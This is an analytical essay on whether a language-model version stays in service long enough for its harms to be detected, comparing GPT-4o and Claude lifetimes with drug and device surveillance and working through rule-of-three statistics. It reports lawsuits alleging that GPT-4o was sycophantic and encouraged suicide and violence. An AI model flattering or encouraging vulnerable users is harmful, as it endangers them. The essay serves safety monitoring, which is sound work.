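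More allegations followed GPT-4o's removal from ChatGPT. Tech Justice Law's *Michael Lines v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026), filed around the middle of the year, alleges that GPT-4o offered encouragement on the day of a suicide attempt. In June 2026 Florida became the first state to sue OpenAI. The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) accuses the company of misrepresenting ChatGPT's safety and alleges that the chatbot encouraged vulnerable people to kill themselves and helped mass shooters. According to PPC Land, Florida treats sycophancy as a designed feature of GPT-4o and cites OpenAI's own statement of April 2025. eWeek's *42 States Subpoena OpenAI, Days After Its Trillion-Dollar IPO Filing* reports that 42 states demanded records from OpenAI on sycophancy and other subjects eleven days after Florida sued.

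Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia sued OpenAI on 14 October. Their main charge is that the company made unfounded claims of safety, according to *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026). The states also allege dangerous medical advice, encouragement of delusions, and help with violence and suicide, and they accuse OpenAI of rushing out successive models without enough safety testing. Large passages of the eight complaints are identical, so they are better counted as one set of allegations than as eight independent ones. Texas filed its own suit that month (Law360, *Texas Sues OpenAI, Altman Over ChatGPT Safety Claims*).

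OpenAI responded that it had already built protections for children into ChatGPT and would keep improving them (Levy, 2026, *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults*). In November 2026, families' suits against OpenAI were before a San Francisco court, and it was still unclear whether the law could hold the company responsible (KQED, *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths*).

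The evidence in a lawsuit appears before the filing date. Relatives usually read the conversations before they hire a lawyer, and OpenAI may have stored them from the day they took place. If the allegation of internal warnings is true, some of the evidence is older than the model's release. In drug safety terms, a lawsuit is closer to a published case report than to a safety action.

A lawsuit is also weak evidence of how often something happens. If ten in every 100,000 people die by suicide each year, a chatbot with 100 million users would have about 10,000 such deaths among its users each year even if it had no effect on suicide. Individual cases can show that a conversation contained terrible advice, and they do this better than most drug reports because there may be a full transcript. But finding out whether people who used GPT-4o were more likely to die than similar people who didn't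 requires something like the joint registry that exposed the problem with the ASR hip.

### Which GPT-4o do the allegations concern?

Raine died 13 days before OpenAI began rolling out the sycophantic update, so the update played no part in the death. Reversing it only returned users to an earlier GPT-4o. If the parents' account is right, the fault was present in a model that OpenAI then regarded as normal. The rollback may have fixed the obvious problem and left a less visible one in service for months.

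OpenAI counted five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in ChatGPT between its launch and the beginning of May 2025. Someone who talked to it for months could have been talking to two or three different models. OpenAI did not announce the April update in advance because it expected the change to be subtle, and its release notes gave little detail about what was different.

The dated versions in the API all come from 2024, so they are at best similar to the models that ChatGPT ran the following spring. The name `chatgpt-4o-latest` pointed to the version ChatGPT was using, but OpenAI shut it down on 17 February 2026, four days after removing GPT-4o from the app. A lawyer or researcher examining Lines's allegations that June could still send the same messages to three versions of GPT-4o, but could not be certain that any of them was the one that had answered Lines.

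OpenAI gave notice that it would withdraw the August and November 2024 versions of GPT-4o on 14 October 2026, the day the eight states sued. The timing may well be a coincidence, since the same announcement covered several unrelated models. But anyone who learned of the problem from the states' complaints had only nine days left to test the original May version and three months to test the other two.

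OpenAI did not present any of these retirements as a response to harm. It retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT because most people had moved on and, in its view, newer models offered what subscribers had liked about the old one. The rollback is the only event in this history that resembles a safety action against a particular version.

### Research that arrives late

Academic research on a model must go through testing, writing and peer review. Trišović's figures give a rough idea of the delay. For models released in 2023, use in published papers peaked a year and a half after release. If a typical main model followed the same pattern, its use in papers would peak about two months after the developer had retired it.

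If the trend towards earlier peaks continued, the peak would come at about 13 months for models released in 2024 and at under ten months for those released in 2025. Both would fall before a typical retirement, though many papers come out after the peak. The figures also include papers that only used a model as a tool, so safety evaluations may appear more quickly or more slowly.

Medical evaluations can be especially slow because a team testing a chatbot on patients' questions may need ethical approval, doctors to grade the answers and, if it wants to know what happened to the patients, time to follow them. Suppose a team begins three months after a model's release, works for four months and waits eight more for a journal to publish the results. The paper would appear 15 months after the model's release. Other researchers would have about a month to repeat the test on a model with a typical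 life of 16 months. A recent Anthropic model, with a life of 12 to 14 months, would already be gone from Anthropic's API. If the developer released a new version every two months, it would have brought out about seven newer models in the same line by then.

Posting the paper online before peer review removes eight of the fifteen months in this example. After the remaining seven, a doctor who reads the result may already be using a newer model. Readers of such a study therefore have to ask whether its result was right for the version tested and whether it still holds for the one in use today.

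Codex was an early case of researchers losing the model they were studying. In March 2023, OpenAI gave three days' notice, which was too short to finish most experiments or run another test for a journal reviewer. One model apparently remained available into 2024, but someone who doubted a Codex paper in 2025 could not have used it to check the result.

Models can also disappear from public comparisons without being retired. In *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), Singh and colleagues found that Arena, which ranks models by users' votes, had stopped including 205 of 243 public models (84%) in its blind comparisons without announcing the change. Many developers may still have been serving those models, and anyone could still run the ones with published weights.

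Once Arena drops a model, it collects no new votes on it. The model's rating then rests on comparisons with older rivals, on the questions people were asking at the time. Suppose model A beat B in 2024, C beat B in 2025, and A and C never met. Arena has to rank A against C using their results against B, and the ranking goes wrong if users' questions changed in between, for example from short requests for facts to long programming tasks. Arena measures preference and was never meant to detect harm, but its votes were among the few public records of how people reacted to one model beside another, and most of the models had stopped receiving them.

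### What a late finding is still good for

A finding about a withdrawn version can improve the tests for later ones. After rolling back the faulty update, which had been in service for five days, OpenAI began adding sycophancy tests to its pre-launch checks and committed to letting behaviour problems block a release even when other results looked good.

Outside investigators can do something similar by sending the messages from an old complaint to newer models. If a newer model gives the same dangerous advice, the old case is evidence about a product in current use. If it doesn't, the developer may have fixed the fault, or the fault may appear only in a longer conversation or when the model remembers some detail about the user. OpenAI found that ChatGPT's memory of a user sometimes made sycophancy worse, so replaying one message with no history could miss the problem. Good tests would reproduce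 whole conversations, and would repeat each one many times because a model can answer the same message differently each time.

Courts can act on harm from a retired version too. The families are suing OpenAI, and the states object to what the company told the public about ChatGPT over several generations of models, so retiring a version ends neither kind of case. A subpoena can also reach internal test results and complaint records that outsiders could not have obtained while the model was running. If the developer has preserved the weights, a court or regulator might one day ask it to run the old model again.

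Some copies of a retired model may also still be in use. Microsoft, for example, lets customers run fine-tuned versions of the August 2024 GPT-4o for nine months after OpenAI shuts down the original. If someone finds a fault in that model next summer, it could still be a reason to switch those versions off.

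## Is one version's life long enough to detect a harm?

One version's life is long enough to detect a harm that appears soon after use and that somebody records, even a rare one if millions of people use the version. It is too short to detect a harm that takes longer to appear than the version stays in service, no matter how many people use it. Recent Claude models have lasted about 420 days, less than half the 2.5 years it took for a quarter of the affected drugs to have their first safety event.

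### The timescales in days

| Product | Period | Median or single value (days) | Spread (days) |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's main line since GPT-5 | One release to the next | 75 | 28 to 98 (full range) |
| Grok Code Fast 1 | Release until traffic fell to half its peak | About 95 | |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Release to removal from GitHub Copilot | 208 | |
| Seven main Claude models released from October 2024 to November 2025 | Service life | 389 | 360 to 427 (full range) |
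| GPT-4o | Time as ChatGPT's default | 451 | |
| Main versions released since 2024 | Service life | 491 | 63 to 927 (full range) |
| Johnson & Johnson's Covid-19 vaccine | Authorisation to pause | 45 | |
| AI-enabled devices | Authorisation to recall | 458 | 263 to 1,092 (middle half) |
| High-risk devices | Approval to first recall | 694 | 365 to 1,059 (middle half) |
| Cancer drugs approved on early evidence | Approval to first safety action | 804 | 475 to 1,388 (middle half) |
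| New US drugs, 2001 to 2010 | Approval to first safety event | 1,534 | 913 to 2,192 (middle half) |
| Rofecoxib | Approval to withdrawal | 1,960 | |
| DePuy ASR hip | First use to worldwide recall | About 2,600 | |

The answer depends heavily on the medical product used for comparison. After 420 days, nearly half of the recalls of AI-enabled devices had happened, and just over a quarter of the first recalls of high-risk devices had. Safety actions came unusually quickly for the cancer drugs that Mooghali and colleagues studied, yet fewer than a quarter of the first actions had happened by then.

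A quarter of the affected drugs had their first safety event by day 913. By then, a developer that releases a new version every 60 days would have released 15 more versions.

The medical figures cover only products that turned out to have a problem. Only about 8% of all the new drugs had an event by day 913, because most never had one. The table therefore shows only that a process as slow as the one for drugs would usually finish after a model version had left service, not what share of faults in language models will go unnoticed.

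Safety actions also take longer to finish than to start. Lee and colleagues found that 108 of 182 recalls of AI-enabled devices were still unresolved when their study ended, including 20 that had been open for more than three years.

### How many users does it take?

Suppose a version harms each user with probability p. The chance that n users all escape is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for n gives

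n = ln 0.05 ÷ ln(1 − p) ≈ 3 ÷ p,

because ln 0.05 is almost exactly −3 and ln(1 − p) is close to −p when p is small. If a harm affects one user in a million, about three million people have to use the version for a 95% chance of at least one case. This is the rule of three.

The rule also applies when no harm has been seen. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) reminded surgeons that a complication which has not occurred in n operations could still have a risk as high as 3/n. The same is true of tests before a model's launch. If a developer tries 10,000 typical prompts and gets no dangerous answers, the true rate could still be as high as 3 in 10,000. At that rate, a version that answers ten million such prompts a day would give about 3,000 dangerous answers.

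That figure is an upper limit, and the true rate may be far lower. Drug regulators' guidance recommends using the rule to state how common a side effect is when it was found only through reports after launch. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* warns that this can make a side effect that never occurred in trials look more common than it is.

One case is enough to detect a harm only if somebody can recognise that the product caused it. A transcript in which a chatbot recommends a poisonous dose may be enough. A single heart attack or suicide is not, because some would have happened among users anyway, so an investigator has to show that there were more of them than expected.

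Let E be the number of cases expected if the version is harmless. Chance makes the actual count vary around E with a standard deviation of about √E. To keep the risk of a false alarm at 5%, the investigator raises an alarm only when the count exceeds E + 1.645√E. If the version doubles the rate, the expected count is 2E and its standard deviation is √(2E). For an 80% chance of an alarm, the threshold has to lie 0.842 standard deviations below 2E:

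2E − 0.842√(2E) = E + 1.645√E.

Dividing by √E gives √E = 1.645 + 0.842√2 ≈ 2.84, so E is about 8.

This calculation assumes the counts follow a bell curve, which is slightly inaccurate for such small numbers. *Design Considerations*, a chapter on planning studies from the International Agency for Research on Cancer, gives exact tables showing that eight expected cases are enough to detect a rate 2.13 times the normal one. Detecting a doubling takes about nine expected cases, and the investigator would then raise an alarm at 15 or more observed cases.

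This assumes the normal rate is already known. If the investigator has to measure it in an equally large group of people who don't use the version, IARC says that group needs 20 expected cases. A developer could create such a group by giving a new version to half its users and keeping the others on the old one for a while.

The table converts these numbers to days for a version with a steady ten million users, assuming that every case reaches the investigator immediately.

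| Cases per person per year | Cases per year among ten million users | Days for a 95% chance of one case | Days to detect a doubling of a known rate | Days to detect a doubling with a comparison group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 1,000 | 1 | 3 | 7 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 100 | 11 | 33 | 73 |
| 1 in a million | 10 | 110 | 329 | 730 |
| 1 in ten million | 1 | 1,095 | 3,285 | 7,300 |

For the single case, the first column gives the rate at which the version causes the harm. For the doublings, it gives the rate of the harm without the version.

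A version with ten million users therefore gives enough exposure to detect most harms that occur at a rate of at least about one case per 100,000 people a year. At one in a million, an investigator who knows the background rate would need 329 days to detect a doubling, which is most of a version's life. At one in ten million, it would take nine years, and there is about a one in three chance that a 400-day version would be retired without causing any cases.

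Smaller increases take much longer to detect. Suicides occur at roughly the rate in the top row, so a doubling would be visible within days. Detecting a 10% increase would require about 650 expected deaths, or 237 days of use by ten million people, by which time there would have been 65 extra deaths.

### Why the real requirement is higher

In practice, most cases never reach an investigator. If only one in ten does, every wait in the table becomes ten times as long. Finding a single case of a harm that affects one user in a million each year would then take three years instead of 110 days.

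Use of a version is rarely steady. If its traffic halves every H days, its total remaining exposure equals H ÷ ln 2 days at full traffic. Grok Code Fast 1 had an estimated half-life of at most 23 days, which gives at most 33 days at full traffic. With ten million users at the peak and a background rate of one case per 100,000 people a year, about nine background cases would be expected over the entire decline. That is barely enough to detect a doubling, and keeping the version available for another year would add almost no exposure.

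Repeated checks also raise the risk of a false alarm. An investigator who tests the data every month at the 5% level has nine chances of one in nine months. Vaccine monitoring therefore uses sequential tests, which set a higher threshold to allow for repeated checks but need more cases to reach it. *Adjusting for both sequential testing and systematic error in safety surveillance* applied such methods to data on H1N1 flu vaccination. After nine months, the outcomes it tracked averaged 8.5 cases each with one method and 11.7 with another. A real monitoring programme can take most of a year to collect about the number of cases that the simplest calculation requires.

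The expected number can also be wrong. The US Vaccine Safety Datalink, which checks vaccination records every week, tested its method on an older whooping cough vaccine that earlier studies suggested caused more seizures than newer ones. At first, the older vaccine appeared to cause fewer. According to *Vaccine Safety Surveillance Systems*, recorded seizure rates had changed over time, most likely because data collection had improved. Reports about chatbots have a similar problem, since people who read about a lawsuit may report experiences they would otherwise have kept to themselves. A version released after the publicity could therefore look worse than its predecessor even if it isn't.

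### A delay that more users can't shorten

Some harms take time to surface. Suppose people use a version evenly from its release until its retirement T days later, and each harm enters somebody's records L days after the use that caused it. Harm from the last L days of use then enters the records only after retirement. The share recorded before retirement is

1 − L/T,

or zero if L is longer than T.

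But people usually stop using a version well before it is retired. The table compares a version that people use at a steady rate for 400 days with one that they use at a steady rate for 120 days and then stop using, although it stays available until day 400.

| Delay L (days) | 400 days of use: recorded before retirement | 120 days of use: recorded while people still use it | 120 days of use: recorded before retirement |
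|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 92.5% | 75% | 100% |
| 180 | 55% | 0% | 100% |
| 730 | 0% | 0% | 0% |

With a 180-day delay, the shorter usage life is better for the investigator, because every case enters the records while the version is still available for testing. But the first case is recorded two months after everybody has stopped using that version. A warning could no longer protect those users, though it might protect users of the next version.

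Multiplying the share by the number of cases shows why exposure and time are separate limits. If a version causes c cases a day, the number recorded by retirement is

c × T × (1 − L/T) = c × (T − L).

At 100 cases a year and with a 180-day delay, a version in service for 400 days would have about 60 recorded cases by retirement. With ten times as many users, it would have about 600. With a two-year delay, it would have none by retirement, however many people used it.

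Real delays also vary, which can bias the records toward harms that surface quickly. Suppose half of a version's harms surface after 30 days and the other half after 730. If the version retired after 400 days, about 46% of all cases would be on record by then, all of them with the 30-day delay. Anyone who looked only at those records would conclude that the version's harms appear within a month.

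Vaccine researchers correct for delays in recording cases. *Active Surveillance for COVID-19 Vaccine Safety Using Sequential Analysis in Korea* describes monthly checks in which the researchers reduced the expected number of cases to allow for those that had not yet reached the database. Without this correction, recent months would look safer than they were. But the correction works only when some cases have already been recorded, so it could not reveal a harm that nobody has yet had time to develop.

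A harm can be detected in well under a version's life when very many people are exposed and the harm appears quickly. *Responding to Vaccine Safety Signals during Pandemic Influenza* simulated a mass flu vaccination 10,000 times. The monitoring system most often took two months to detect an increase in fever-related seizures, and six months to detect an increase in Guillain-Barré syndrome, a rare nerve disorder. In 10% of the simulations, it never detected the increase in Guillain-Barré syndrome.

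### How far behind is published research?

In *The widening evaluation gap in medical large language model research*, Bin Tareaf, Al-Rajab and Loucif (2026) analysed 11,628 publications on medical language models from January 2023 to June 2026. For randomised trials, the median gap between a model's release and the trial's publication was 21 months, about five months longer than a main version typically stays in service. For preprints, the median gap was three months.

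Bin Tareaf and colleagues found that trials lagged further behind current models than other research did, mainly because 62% of the trials had tested a model family whose developer had stopped releasing new versions, compared with 16% of the preprints. Among studies of families still under development, trials were no further behind than other research. Only 22 trials fell into that group, half of them on GPT-4, so the comparison could easily have missed a modest delay caused by the length of trials. Still, researchers could evidently shorten the lag a good deal by starting with newer models.

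*Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of 18,574 papers from many fields, supports this. When researchers tested them, the models in the median paper were 10.45 points behind the best available on Epoch AI's index, about half the gap between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5. The lag was 3.52 points among papers that stated when they tested the models, so imprecise dates may account for some of the larger figure.

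Most papers still appear before the model is retired. Wolfrath, Conroy and colleagues (2026), in *Model Retirement Creates Reproducibility Risk in Biomedical AI Publications*, examined 8,931 mentions of models in 5,242 biomedical papers. The model had already been retired by publication in only 2.9% of cases, and in 42% it had been retired or was due to be within two years. Where a retirement date was known, it averaged 546 days after publication, which gives other researchers a reasonable chance to repeat the work.

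GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 raise that average a lot because OpenAI kept them running for unusually long. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was in service for a more typical length of time, and a third of the 172 papers that used it came out after its retirement. The 42% is also out of date, because Wolfrath and colleagues treated GPT-4o as having no retirement date and OpenAI has since announced one. Depending on when the 1,318 mentions of GPT-4o appeared, the share could now be as high as 56%.

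### Are drug delays mostly bureaucracy?

Comparing a version's life with the time to a drug safety action may be unfair, because much of that time goes on paperwork and negotiation. A company that can replace a model overnight could act much sooner. The first strong evidence against rofecoxib came after 13 months, about as long as a recent Claude model lasts, but the drug wasn't withdrawn until 51 months later.

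Better monitoring could also have produced some drug signals sooner. *Signal Detection and Monitoring Based on Longitudinal Healthcare Data* describes a test by Brown and colleagues on six years of records from about eight million insured people. Their sequential method found the known harms of four out of five drugs and raised no false alarm for two harmless ones. But Brown and colleagues already knew which harms to look for, as did the researchers who studied rofecoxib records.

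This objection is right that the time to action is a poor guide to how quickly anyone could detect a harm. But the medical system also supplies the evidence, through compulsory reports, health records and registries. Removing the regulators' deliberations from the rofecoxib timeline still leaves 13 months and a trial of 8,076 people. Much of this system has no equivalent for language models. Even among FDA-registered AI healthcare tools, only 9% include a plan for monitoring after launch, according to a review cited in *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (Dolin, Li et al., 2025).

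Several researchers want to build a system for reporting problems with AI. *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* (2025) proposes collecting people's reports and analysing them together, and draws on the US system for reporting reactions to vaccines. *Beyond Training* (2026) argues that a regulator should run the reporting, as one does for drugs, because the company that operates a model may not want its problems known. It also recommends designing the system to pick out a few severe events among many minor ones, since average performance reveals little about the severe ones.

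Even perfect safety monitoring could not have found the ASR hip's later failures in its first 420 days, because the parts had not yet worn out. Some harms from language models also take time to develop, such as a person's growing dependence on a chatbot or a cancer that goes untreated after bad advice.

### Don't providers have instant logs?

A model provider can record every question and answer as it happens, along with the version that produced the answer, whereas a drug company doesn't know when each patient takes a pill. OpenAI noticed the fault in its GPT-4o update within three days of starting the rollout. If the harm is visible in the text, the delay L is close to zero, and a provider that learns of a fault can search millions of old conversations for other examples. This suggests that language models should be easier to monitor than any drug.

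One version's life is probably long enough to detect many faults. But *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) distinguishes three sources of information for monitoring after launch: how companies integrate and use a model, what happens within particular applications, and the impacts and incidents that follow. A provider's logs cover part of the first two and little of the third. If someone asks about chest pain, receives a reassuring answer and closes the app, the log ends there, and any heart attack that follows appears in a hospital's records under the patient's name.

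Connecting a model's use to health outcomes is difficult. *Towards Multi-Method Evaluation of AI in Health* (2026) treats monitoring health outcomes as a long-term ideal, and notes that different organisations hold the relevant data and that privacy rules and technical obstacles hinder such monitoring. When a hospital or software company builds a product on a model, it may know much more about the outcome than the model's provider does.

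Harmful text isn't always easy to identify either. *Testing the Black Box* (2026), on consumer health chatbots, points out that an answer can be factually correct and still reassure someone too much or discourage them from seeing a doctor. Human reviewers may disagree about such answers. An AI reviewer can read far more of them, but it may be biased toward agreeable replies, as the chatbot is.

Rare harms are harder to detect within one version's life. Suppose a version has ten million conversations a day, one in a million is harmful, and an automated reviewer catches every harmful one but wrongly flags one safe conversation in a thousand. Each day it would flag ten harmful conversations and about 10,000 safe ones, and somebody would have to check all of them or a sample. For reasons like this, Dolin and colleagues recommend statistical tests that need few checked cases.

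Outside investigators usually can't see the logs, so they may not be able to detect a fault quickly even when the provider can. They have to test the model themselves while it is available, or wait for users to share their conversations.

### Does retirement solve the problem?

A short life limits the damage a faulty version can do. The median drug in the worldwide study of withdrawals stayed on sale for 18 years. If a drug and a model version each caused 100 cases of harm a year, the drug would cause 1,800 cases over those 18 years, and a version used for 400 days would cause about 110. Nobody can start using a retired version on the platform that withdrew it, so rapid replacement could protect people even from faults that no one ever discovers.

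Retirement gives that protection only if the next version doesn't have the same fault. If it does, the 100 cases a year continue. Providers mostly retire versions to free capacity or simplify their range, so there is no particular reason to expect a retirement to remove an undiscovered fault. Training the next version may remove the fault by accident or introduce a new one.

Retiring a version also doesn't help people who have already used it. DePuy's recall stopped surgeons from implanting more ASR hips, but thousands of patients still needed monitoring. If a chatbot gave many people the same wrong advice about a medicine, they may keep following it after the version is retired, and nobody can warn them until someone discovers the error.

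Some customers can also keep using a version after its public retirement date, through dedicated capacity from OpenAI or on a cloud platform. Others lose access much earlier. GitHub withdrew Claude Sonnet 4.6 from most Copilot customers on 1 September 2026, 196 days after its release, but let individual subscribers on annual plans keep it. An investigator who assumed that everyone stopped using a version on the same day would misjudge how many people it could still affect.

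### Is the version the right unit?

Successive versions have a lot in common. Their developer may reuse training data and methods, and many users move from one version to the next, as Demirer and colleagues found with Claude Sonnet. Someone who has used Claude for two years has been exposed to one product for a long time, even if its weights changed several times.

A line of language models, counted as a whole, lasts long enough for the slower kind of surveillance. A quarter of the affected drugs had their first event within 913 days, and the Opus line began more than 1,000 days ago. The FDA takes a similar approach to high-risk devices when it lists recalls under the original approval. *Beyond Training* suggests that the unit of analysis should be the deployed system as people use it, which would include the instructions, filters and software around the model.

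Combining versions works well if they share the fault. Suppose six versions get equal use and all of them double the rate of some harm. An investigator who pools them needs nine expected cases in total, or 1.5 per version, which would be too few to detect the harm from any one version alone.

If only one version has the fault, pooling hides it. The overall rate then rises by only a sixth. IARC gives a formula for the expected number of cases needed to detect a rate R times the normal one, with the same 5% and 80% as before:

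E = [(1.645 + 0.842) ÷ (2(√R − 1))]².

This gives nine for R = 2 and about 241 for R = 7/6. About 40 of the 241 would come from the faulty version's period, more than four times as many as a separate test of that version would need.

Testing each version separately also makes false alarms more likely. With six tests at the 5% level, the chance of at least one false alarm is about one in four. Testing at the 1% level lowers that chance to about 6%, but raises the number of expected cases needed from nine to about 15, which is still far fewer than 241.

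Medical devices have the same difficulty. Dubin and colleagues cite research in which the median number of approved changes to high-risk devices ranged from 6.5 to 50, and so many changes can result in what is essentially a different device. Faults can also pass from one product to another. *Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use* notes that US rules don't stop a manufacturer from basing a new device's clearance on its similarity to one that another company has voluntarily recalled.

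The line is therefore the better unit for finding a slow harm that many versions share, and the version is better for finding a fault that one release introduced. An investigator can do both analyses with the same data if each record identifies the version, but at present many don't. Bin Tareaf and colleagues found that about a third of the studies that named a model family gave too little detail to determine which system the researchers had tested, as did half of the randomised trials.
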